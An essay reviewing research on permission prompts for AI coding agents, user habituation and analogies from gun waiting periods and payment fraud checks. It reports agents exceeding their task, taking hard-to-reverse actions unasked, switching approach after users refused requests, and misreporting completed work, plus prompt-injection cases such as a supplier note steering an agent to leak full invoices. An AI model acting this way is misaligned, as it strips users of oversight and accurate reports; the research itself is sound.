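When an AI agent proposes a change to a shared program, a person usually decides whether to accept it. Reviewers face the same agents for months, so code review can show how their decisions change over a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals in 2025 in *Habituation at the Gate*. Approvals rose from 28 percent in people's earliest reviews to 42 percent in their latest, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. The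 reviewers who became more approving also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

But the agents may have improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of their work with fewer comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and couldn't rule this out. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no clear decline in the length, variety or specificity of the comments that people did write. This is evidence against reviewers having stopped reading, although a reviewer who approves something without looking leaves no comment to analyse. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of inattention, because the right answer to the dangerous prompt was the same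 no matter when it appeared.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Even a user who reads every prompt may not learn what the action will do. Programmers routinely run a command called "cargo build", which turns source code into a working program. If the program relies on a malicious outside component, the same command can also read the user's passwords and keys. The prompt shows "cargo build" in both cases.

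*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports cover February 2024 to March 2026 and include confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge. Since people mostly report what goes wrong, these numbers don't measure how often prompts work.

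Prompts can also be hard to read even when the action is simple. In one example Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. If the user had accepted, Codex could have used the same command to alter many other files without asking.

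Sometimes an action is dangerous only because of what came before it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a spreadsheet. The agent then requests permission to send the spreadsheet to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file's name looks normal, so even a careful person could easily approve the request.

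Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on requests like this one. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but also combined them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices. Twenty people used each prompt.

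| | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions, history and consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with so few people the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference when the danger depended on several earlier steps; people approved seven of 30 such bad requests with either prompt. People also took about twice as long with the better prompts as with the short description, and refused a few more good requests.

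A clearer prompt can therefore help people who are paying attention, but it may not help someone on their fiftieth prompt. Half of the requests in this experiment were malicious, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare. In daily use, a longer prompt might even make things worse if people stop reading altogether because each prompt takes 30 seconds to read.

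### How many prompts it takes to catch one dangerous action

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often an agent attempts something dangerous, and it surely varies with the agent and the task. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action. If people catch a share *q* of these, the number of prompts it takes to catch one is

1,000 / q

At Anthropic's catch rate of 13.6 percent, a user would answer about 7,350 prompts for every dangerous action they stopped. At five seconds each, that would take roughly ten hours, and about six other dangerous actions would get through in that time.

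| Catch rate | Prompts per catch | Time per catch at five seconds a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 5,900 | 8 hours |
| 13.6% (overall) | 7,350 | 10 hours |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 20,000 | 28 hours |

Five seconds may be too low. The people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which would raise the total to 16 hours. Neither estimate includes the time needed to resume work after an interruption.

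By the same arithmetic, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, people shown the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would spend about 10 hours reviewing requests for each dangerous action they caught. With the prompt that stated the consequence, they would spend about 12 hours. The clearer prompt catches far more dangerous actions, but people also spend longer on every harmless request. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that people would stay as alert as they were in the experiment, where half of the requests were malicious.

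Spending ten hours on prompts for each catch can still be worthwhile. If the user's time is worth 40 euros an hour, each catch costs about 400 euros, so the prompts are worth having if the average dangerous action would do more damage than that. Stopping the agent from buying a ticket for the wrong week would barely cover the cost, but stopping it from deleting a company's customer records would save far more. However, the user spends the ten hours even when the harm would have fallen on someone else, which gives them a reason to switch the prompts off, as many Claude Code users do.

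The number of refusals is a poor measure of how much harm permission prompts prevent. Claude Code users refuse about 3 percent of prompts, or about 220 out of 7,350. If only one of those 220 refused commands were dangerous, the other 219 would be commands that the user disliked, didn't understand or wanted done differently. Some of those refusals are useful because they keep the work on track, but a provider that counted them all as prevented harm would greatly overrate its prompts.

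The result depends most on how often a prompt concerns a dangerous action. If the agent asked only about a riskier group of actions, of which one in 20 was dangerous, a user with the same catch rate would stop one dangerous action for every 147 prompts, or about 12 minutes of clicking. The catch rate might also rise, since people would see fewer prompts and have more reason to read them. But the provider would need to know which actions belong in that group, and a rule based only on the tool, the recipient and the file name would have left out the spreadsheet for the auditor.

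## Do costly permission steps select careful users?

Users can turn off many permission prompts, so over time they split into those who keep answering them and those who don't. If this friction worked as a screen, the people who ended up delegating most would also delegate well. Anthropic has published the most useful data on this because it can link a Claude Code user's sessions over time.

### Approving less and interrupting more

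Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common. Users with about 10 sessions stopped the agent partway through 5 percent of its turns, compared with around 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.)

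Anthropic thinks people supervise differently as they gain skill, moving from checking each action in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But people may also have become less vigilant. They may have tired of the prompts and turned them off, and they may now interrupt more because they can no longer refuse an action beforehand.

The published rates fit both explanations. Suppose people who approve manually interrupt 1 percent of turns, people who auto-approve interrupt 21 percent, and neither rate changes with experience. If auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent, although nobody has become more watchful. The real gap between the two groups is probably smaller, so the shift toward auto-approval may explain only part of the published increase.

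Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In 32 percent of cases the user wanted to correct the agent or add technical information, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Experienced users are also unusual, since someone who signed up in September had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. People that keen may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning.

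Data on results give some support to the idea that people gain skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well the user understood the task in each of about 400,000 sessions. On average, a novice's instruction led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Among similar tasks, 15 percent of novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

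People who know their subject therefore seem to delegate more to the agent and get more from it. But knowing a subject is different from having used the tool for months. A successful session can also be unsafe, since it can pass every test even if the agent has copied a password into a public file. Experienced users interrupt more often per turn than new users, but they may interrupt less often per action. If new users' turns are as short as subject novices' and experienced users' turns are as long as subject experts', interruptions fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133.

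A provider could test vigilance directly by showing a fake dangerous action in auto-approved sessions and checking whether experienced users stop it in time. Another test is possible because the default changed in August 2026, and new users on most plans now start in auto mode. If interruptions rose because people turned off the prompts, users who never had prompts should interrupt often from their first sessions. If they rose because people gained skill, these users should interrupt rarely at first and more often as they learn.

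### Turning the prompts off for good

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. It also reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts a program such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because Python can run any code the agent writes, including code that deletes files. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule therefore allowed almost anything if these percentages are shares of all active users, or about half did if they are shares of the people who wrote rules.

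Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62 percent combines very different choices, because someone who stops prompts for a command that lists files has given up little protection. Bypass mode can also be reasonable if the agent is isolated from anything important.

Still, these figures point to a substitution problem. A provider that makes prompts strict may assume that users will choose between answering them and not delegating. In fact they have a third choice, which is to delegate without any prompts. It makes sense for a user to turn prompts off if

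N(c − b) > k

where *N* is the number of prompts the user still expects to face, *c* is the cost of answering one, *b* is the damage to the user that each prompt prevents on average, and *k* is the one-time trouble of turning them off. Harm to other people doesn't appear in the formula, because the user doesn't bear it. Impatient people have a high *c*, and heavy users have a high *N*.

Careful people may have a high *c* too, because reading the prompts takes time. Suppose we measure everything in seconds of the user's time, and turning the prompts off takes 120 seconds.

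| | Cost of each prompt | Damage to the user it prevents | Prompts after which turning them off pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts, own files at risk | 20 | 30 | never |
| Reads prompts, mostly other people's data at risk | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Clicks without reading | 2 | 0 | 60 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why keeping the prompts is a poor sign of care. The second user has good reason to opt out early because reading every prompt takes effort, while the third has less reason to because ignoring them is hardly any trouble.

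A strict permission prompt can protect less than a lighter check if some users turn it off. Suppose users who see the prompts catch 60 percent of the dangerous actions in their sessions. A quarter of users switch to bypass mode, and they use the agent so heavily that half of all dangerous actions happen in their sessions. The prompts then catch only 30 percent of dangerous actions overall. A lighter check that caught 40 percent would do better if nobody turned it off. Users who would have kept the prompts would be less protected, but those who would have bypassed them would be much safer.

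In Claude Code, automated review, called auto mode, demands less of the user and, in Anthropic's experiment, was far better than people at catching dangerous commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the review blocked something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Some of those actions were probably harmless, but in bypass mode almost all of them would have gone ahead. While auto mode is on, it ignores users' broadest standing rules, so a rule that allows all Python commands doesn't exempt those commands from review. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

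### The same person can be careful and careless

Screening works best if care is a lasting trait. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed described caution that varied with the request. They considered how far the agent's access extended, what could go wrong, whether they could undo the action and whether it fitted the task. Nearly all were comfortable giving an agent read-only access, and 81 percent were more willing to approve access if it had clear limits. About 69 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67 percent were less willing to approve a request that didn't match the task. More than half would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer.

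Caution also depended on circumstances. About 82 percent were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31 percent were more careful at work than on personal projects. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would not read anything, and would just test the result and ship it. If this person passed a permission step on a quiet day, that would be weak evidence of how they delegate before a deadline.

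About 22 percent of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. That could reflect care, but Salerno and colleagues didn't observe whether these people made better decisions. Respondents also supervised the agent in other ways. Half set limits in advance, 69 percent interrupted or redirected it while it worked, and 52 percent checked the result afterwards. A person who does all three may be very careful and still approve every prompt. However, 40 percent said they sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring.

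Permission also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several permission requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. That interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for what goes wrong after people delegate, and sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 types. The most common, at 15 percent, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In about 8 percent, the agent did work outside the task, and in 4 percent it took serious or hard-to-reverse actions without asking. Only 1 percent were complaints that an agent asked when it should have gone ahead. People post about what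 annoys or alarms them, so these shares don't measure how often each failure happens.

Mittal and colleagues then showed examples to 73 experienced users. The more serious users considered a type of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice. This is a problem for the idea that watchful users can replace prompts with interruptions, because people can interrupt only what they notice. Checking the agent's own report afterwards may not help either. In about 10 percent of the Reddit failures, the agent had misreported what it did. For example, one agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unchanged.

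Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than users who only thought it could happen, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to cope with the failure or just got used to it, and the same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's experienced users. The study also recruited people who delegate often, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure.

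Of these users, those who had experienced the failure tended to say they would give clearer instructions or check more, while those who had only imagined it were more likely to say they would change the agent's permissions. One participant who had seen an agent exceed its task now reviews every change before saving it permanently. A provider that looked only at permission settings would miss that kind of care.

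### Do people know when to delegate?

Because friction tends to keep the most optimistic users, it helps only if their expectations are roughly right.

In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between two AI agents to make decisions for them, one guided by written instructions and the other by data. When one agent matched a person's preferences better, 56 percent of people chose it, which was not reliably different from guessing. Yet 82 percent chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. People acted sensibly on beliefs that were often wrong, and a delay or a long form would not have corrected those beliefs.

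People can learn from an agent's mistakes, but slowly. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Someone who should have lowered an estimate from 80 to 60 percent would have stopped at about 70. Stronger belief in the AI's accuracy made people more likely to delegate, but their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect on whether they delegated.

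Users can also be wrong about what data an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. Some requests included data that the task didn't require. When people recognised this, they refused about 63 percent of the time. When they wrongly thought the data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time, despite a warning that the assistant might ask for too much. People who knew more about AI and used it more often tended to share more. Participants may have shared more than usual because no real data was at stake, but the result is a further reason to doubt that experienced users are automatically more cautious.

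### Does delegation attract dishonest people?

Some people might delegate to distance themselves from something dishonest. They would then be willing to put up with the friction of permission steps for a bad reason, and requiring those steps could leave a worse group of users than open access would.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which people reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple machine agent.

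| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could get the machine to cheat without spelling out how. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whatever the method of giving instructions, and they were about as honest as the people in the first experiment, who had no choice. If delegation had attracted people who wanted to distance themselves from a lie, more people would probably have delegated when the instructions were vague, and those who chose to delegate would probably have cheated more than those who had no choice. The margins of error were roughly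 10 percentage points either way for the vaguer methods, so a modest effect is still possible. But the method of giving instructions seems to have changed people's behaviour much more than it changed who delegated.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as users of current agents do, and about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die-roll game. Afterwards, 74 percent said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest people, so they might be the first to stop delegating if it became more trouble. But most of the cheaters also preferred to do the task themselves.

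An older experiment did find that dishonest people were more likely to choose a machine. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), people in Zurich tossed coins in private and reported how many tosses had earned them money. Everyone reported in the same way the first time, then repeated the task and chose whether to tell a person over Skype or fill in an online form. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported the first time, so someone who had reported nine successes was about 16 points more likely to choose it than someone who had reported five.

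The two studies may differ because the form in the Zurich experiment let people avoid lying to another person. In the die-roll experiments, people who did the task themselves also reported to a computer, so delegating didn't spare them an awkward conversation. This suggests that having to explain a request to a person might deter some dishonest users, but it gives no particular reason to expect that a slow menu would.

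### Measuring care before people choose

None of these studies measured both how much friction people would tolerate and how carefully they delegated. Even Yan assigned people to a permission design instead of letting them pick one. Prompts clearly select users in some way, probably by how much they use the agent and how they value their time, but there is no good evidence that they select for care. The low catch rates among people who answer prompts suggest that any link between tolerating prompts and delegating carefully is weak.

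A better study could follow the Zurich experiment, in which Maréchal and colleagues estimated people's honesty before giving them a choice. A provider could similarly measure how careful new users are by showing each of them several fake dangerous commands while everyone still had permission prompts, and only then make bypass mode available.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users refuse most of the fake commands, and that 200 of these careful users (20 percent) and 3,600 of the other 9,000 (40 percent) later switch to bypass mode. Keeping the prompts would then be a sign of care, but a weak one, because careful users would make up 13 percent of those who kept them, compared with 10 percent of all users. If careful users switched at the higher rate instead, the prompts would be driving away the people most likely to read them.

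## What has happened where tests, delays and warnings guard high-stakes actions?

AI agents are too new for anyone to have studied the long-term effects of their permission steps. Delays and checks on other risky actions, such as buying a handgun or sending money to a stranger, have a longer record.

These steps can reduce harm by selection, delay or detection. Suppose a bank holds a £5,000 payment for a day. The hold may work by selection, because some customers find it too much trouble and give up, which changes who makes such payments. It may work by delay, because a customer has time to realise that an investment adviser is a fraudster. It may also work by detection, if the bank's staff use the day to look into the receiving account. Selection works only if the step is harder for the people who would do harm, delay only if people would change their minds or the danger would pass in the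 meantime, and detection only if someone can tell a bad action from a good one.

### Waiting for a handgun

Some American states make people wait a few days to receive a handgun after they start to buy it. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in these state laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 percent. They also studied the Brady Act, a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait in some states. Gun homicides fell by about 17 percent there too, and gun suicides by about 6 percent, according to *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017). The researchers estimate that the existing laws prevent about 750 gun homicides a year and that extending them to every state would prevent another 910, as MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save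 lives* (2017) reports.

A waiting period for gun purchases may help by giving an enraged buyer time to calm down. It probably doesn't work by making some buyers give up, as waiting does in the theory of ordeals. Malhotra, Poliquin and Luca (2020), in *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation*, stress that the laws don't restrict who can own a gun. A collector and someone in a rage both get the gun a few days later. Nobody knows exactly why the wait works, and Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* mentions another possibility, that the opportunity for some crimes passes. The Brady Act also required background checks, so the 1994 change alone can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the checks. Comparisons between states can also reflect other differences between them.

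The wait matters very little to a collector, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants a gun for protection from a violent former partner. It also does nothing about people who already own a gun.

Few mistakes with AI agents come from a passing mood. A user who lets an agent delete a folder by mistake is usually wrong about what it contains, and waiting a day won't correct that unless someone looks inside. A delay would help more if the user told the agent at midnight to send an angry email to a manager.

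### Proving who is paying

European rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity in two of three ways, using something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). This takes the account holder a few seconds, but a thief who has only a stolen card number can't do it. The check screens people much better than a queue could, because it depends on what they have rather than on how much trouble they will tolerate.

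The best data come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. For card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. These data are observational, and thieves look for payments that skip the check, so part of the gap may be fraud that has moved from authenticated payments to unauthenticated ones.

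Card fraud was also 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require the check (EBA, 2025). But payments to recipients outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when they passed strong authentication, so the check can't explain the whole difference. In France, fraud on online card payments halved between 2018 and 2025, according to a Banque de France speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, though other defences probably improved over those years too.

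Bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with higher fraud rates on payments that passed the check than on those that skipped it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to many of the skipped transfers being safe anyway, such as those between a customer's own accounts. The comparison of Claude Code's permission modes had a similar weakness, because riskier work may have been concentrated in one mode.

Strong authentication is weak against transfers that criminals persuade people to make themselves, because the real account holder passes every check. Such transfers made up 74 percent of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65 percent a year earlier. Some scammers phone people and pretend to be their bank, which is why the Banque de France (2026) reminds customers that a bank never needs their help to stop a suspicious payment. A user who approves an agent's action can be in the same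 position as these victims, since a fingerprint proves who approved the action but not that they understood it.

The check also stops some honest purchases. EuroCommerce's *Measuring the impact on Strong Customer Authentication in Europe* (2021), a letter from retailers, estimated that 31 percent of transactions were failing, compared with 2 to 5 percent before the rules. Card-scheme data from early 2021, cited in the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to PSD2 Questionnaire Interview* (2022), showed that about 22 percent of browser payments and up to 53 percent of in-app payments failed when the bank asked for the extra check. Both groups represent businesses that wanted looser rules, and both figures date from when banks and shops were still introducing the system. Some of those buyers presumably succeeded on a later try.

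Even at a much lower failure rate, the check would stop many more honest buyers than thieves. About 68 of every 100,000 remote card payments in 2024 were fraudulent. Suppose the check halved fraud, preventing another 68, but also made one honest purchase in 50 fail. It would then stop about 29 honest purchases for each fraud it prevented. The average fraudulent card payment is about €76, so on these numbers the check is worthwhile if a failed honest purchase costs the buyer and the shop together less than about €2.60 on average.

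### Letting small payments through

To limit this burden, the rules let payment companies skip strong authentication in some cases, including contactless payments in shops. Fedorova's *SCA rules threaten existing PSP-merchant relationships* gives €30 as the amount above which a remote card payment may need it. In 2024, strong authentication covered 40 percent of electronic card payments by number and 64 percent by value, so the payments it covered were larger on average.

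The EBA and ECB report fraud rates for remote card payments that skipped the check. These rates cover the second half of 2024 and are converted to euros.

| Why the payment skipped the check | Fraud per €1,000 paid |
|---|---|
| Small amount | €1.10 |
| Recipient on the customer's trusted list | €0.20 |
| Recurring payment | €1.30 |
| Payment company judged it low-risk | €0.80 |
| Merchant charged the card under an earlier agreement | €1.20 |

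The average for all remote card payments in 2024 was €0.91, so the payments companies judged low-risk were only slightly safer than average. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may target payments that qualify for common exemptions.

Small payments had slightly more fraud per euro than average, but exempting them can still be sensible. At €1.10 of fraud per €1,000, the expected fraud on a €30 payment is about 3 cents. If a buyer's time is worth €40 an hour, that equals three seconds of it, and most people need longer than that to find their phone. The expected fraud on a €1,000 payment equals about 100 seconds.

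A thief could get around a simple threshold by making many small payments, so the exemption also limits the number of payments or their total value. Companies also have a reason to use the exemptions carefully, because a company that skips the check is liable if the payment was unauthorised. It can use the low-risk exemption, which covers remote payments of up to €500, only if its fraud rate is low.

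### Holding a payment while the bank checks

Strong authentication misses scams in which someone tricks a customer into sending money. UK consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Since October 30, 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours, but it must tell the customer why, according to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*. Banks don't have to use this power. It is meant to give them more time to assess suspicious payments, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024). The hold is therefore mainly for detection, although it also gives customers time to think.

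Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of scams sent through the UK's main instant payment system was about 21 percent lower after October 2024 than in 2023, or £73 million less a year. This decline can't be attributed to holds, because another rule took effect three weeks before banks gained the power to hold payments. That rule, which Frontier was evaluating, required banks to reimburse most victims, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Scams fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which suggests that the prospect of paying for fraud pushed banks to catch more of it.

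Banks also changed many things at once. About 20 firms told Frontier Economics that they had improved their own monitoring since 2023, about 15 had changed their warnings and eight had introduced holds on high-risk payments. Some had also set up specialist teams to phone customers and try to convince them that they were being scammed. Nobody has separated the effects of these measures.

The true fall in fraud may also be smaller. Annual losses from scams using international payments, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, were £39 million higher in 2025 than in 2023. Some of that increase may be fraud that moved from payments the rule does cover. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that take months to come to light. It says romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. These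 victims have often had weeks to reconsider between payments, so another three days is unlikely to change their minds unless the bank tells them something new.

Little is known about how much these measures hinder honest customers. Firms gave Frontier no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One stakeholder reported that the share of payments completed fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant through one type of bank payment. Some payments of this type took six to 16 screens.

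Many people skip some warnings, as they do permission prompts. In a survey reported by FF News, a financial technology site, only 36 percent of high street bank customers and 30 percent of online bank customers said they read every warning. Three quarters of British adults doubted that holding payments for up to 72 hours was effective. These are opinions, and the public may be wrong about which measures work.

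### When an agent does the shopping

UK and EU rules require payment companies to use strong authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Another firm, Ashurst, says the requirement also applies when an AI agent starts a payment for someone or sets up an agreement that lets a merchant charge them later. Wallets that require a face scan for every purchase, such as ChatGPT Wallet, should therefore be the easiest to make compliant.

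Approving purchases in advance is harder because the authentication code for a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the recipient. A user who tells an agent to "book it if it's under 600 euros" has fixed neither. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a contract can generally let a customer consent in advance to a series of payments by an agent. But authentication is a separate requirement, so the payment company must still establish that the customer is the one making the payment.

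One way around this is an agreement with a merchant, under which the customer authenticates once and the merchant can then charge the card without a new check each time. This works well for a weekly grocery order from the same shop, but much less well for an agent comparing ten airlines when the user has never bought from most of them.

Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that agent payments in the EU were still at the pilot stage in March 2026, with open questions about authentication and liability. Ashurst says it is unclear who would be liable if an agent exceeded its instructions. Pinsent Masons reports that eBay has already restricted certain agents, while the payment company Worldpay has changed its fraud and refund practices to accommodate agents.

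The EU has agreed on a new payments regulation, but it won't settle these questions soon. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected the regulation to be published in the second half of 2026 and compliance to be required in the first half of 2028. Regulators must also write new technical standards for authentication. Until then, agents have to work under rules designed for a person at a checkout.

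### Scoring drivers and testing investors

Tesla's test for access to its driving software looks more like an entry gate for agents. In 2021 the company began deciding who could try the beta version of the software, Full Self-Driving, partly by how well they drove. According to Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills*, owners could request access after a week of good scores on a scale from zero to 100, based on five factors including hard braking.

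Tesla first required drivers to have a perfect safety score to get its Full Self-Driving beta, then accepted 99, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99*. Loveday (2022) reported in *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* that the minimum had fallen to about 91 by June 2022. Tesla later dropped the requirement for everyone in North America who had bought the software, which by then cost $15,000, according to InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*.

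No one seems to have published a comparison of crashes among drivers with different scores, so people outside Tesla can't tell whether the score requirement made the roads safer. Tesla could have tested this by comparing drivers just above each threshold with those just below, who were probably almost as careful but didn't yet have the software.

The score may also have measured the wrong skill. A later version of the formula, published in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, raises the predicted number of collisions by about 32 percent if the car forces the driver out of automated steering, but otherwise excludes driving with the automation on. It mainly measures how people drive by themselves, but the danger of the beta depends on how well they supervise the software. People can also change their behaviour to protect a score. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out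 Who Will Tolerate FSD* (2021), a commentary friendly to Tesla, mocks the claim that drivers would run red lights rather than lose points.

Britain's checks on new cryptocurrency investors have no published results that would help here either. Since October 2023, people investing with a firm for the first time have had to wait 24 hours, as Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors* explains, and the firm must assess whether they understand the risks. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* examined whether firms followed the rules, but not whether customers made better decisions. According to Ashurst, some firms steered customers into categories that didn't fit them, or worded the risk warning to encourage them to continue. These firms earn money from the customers who pass the checks, and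 so do companies that sell AI agents.

### What agent permissions could borrow

Requiring approval above a set amount has the most support, at least for purchases. For example, a user could let an agent spend up to €30 at a time and €100 a day without approval. The daily limit matters because an agent can make many small purchases faster than a person can, and hostile instructions on a website could make it do so. Other actions have no price to compare with a threshold. A provider could use the number of recipients or files as a rough substitute, but an email to one person can reveal a trade secret, while one to 500 people may only announce a change of address. The payment data can't show how well such a substitute would work.

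A score based on behaviour would have to measure how well people supervise an agent rather than how well they do the work themselves, because a good programmer may still approve everything the agent proposes. The fake dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment come closer to testing that skill. But users who know that a score unlocks more freedom may be careful only until they have earned it, so the provider would have to keep testing them afterwards. The provider would also have to resist lowering the required score just to admit more customers.

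Delaying only the first use slows users down where they have the least experience, such as the first email to a new address or the first purchase from a new shop. The payment data are mixed on whether to trust a recipient afterwards. Fraud was low on remote card payments to recipients on a customer's trusted list, but on bank transfers to trusted recipients it was about 0.004 percent of the value, compared with 0.001 percent for all transfers. A scammer who gets onto the list can be paid again without a new check. For a typical romance scam victim, delaying only the first payment would leave nearly nine others without a delay.

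A first-use delay for agents would therefore need a check during the wait and an approval that expires. If an agent emails an attachment to a new address, the email could wait ten minutes while a second model compares the attachment with the user's request. Few people would notice a ten-minute delay on an email, but a cheap flight could sell out in that time.

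## Does friction still screen when an AI agent can complete the steps?

The tests, forms and settings described so far are designed for people to work through themselves. But someone who wants permission to use an agent probably already has access to an AI. If a provider asks users to explain in writing why they need bypass mode, a chatbot can write the explanation. It can also answer a quiz about the risks, and an agent that can edit files can make the configuration change that was meant to deter casual users.

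In 1973 Michael Spence explained how an action that takes effort, such as getting a degree, can reveal ability to an employer. The action must take more effort for less able people, because otherwise they would do it too. Ordeals depend on a similar difference in effort. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) shows how AI can remove that difference. In the paper's model, a test result has a creative part that depends on expertise and a routine part that AI makes easier. Once AI is good enough, everyone relies on the routine part, and a good result takes the same effort for able and less able people. The test keeps working only if a large enough part of it remains beyond AI, and that part may shrink as AI improves.

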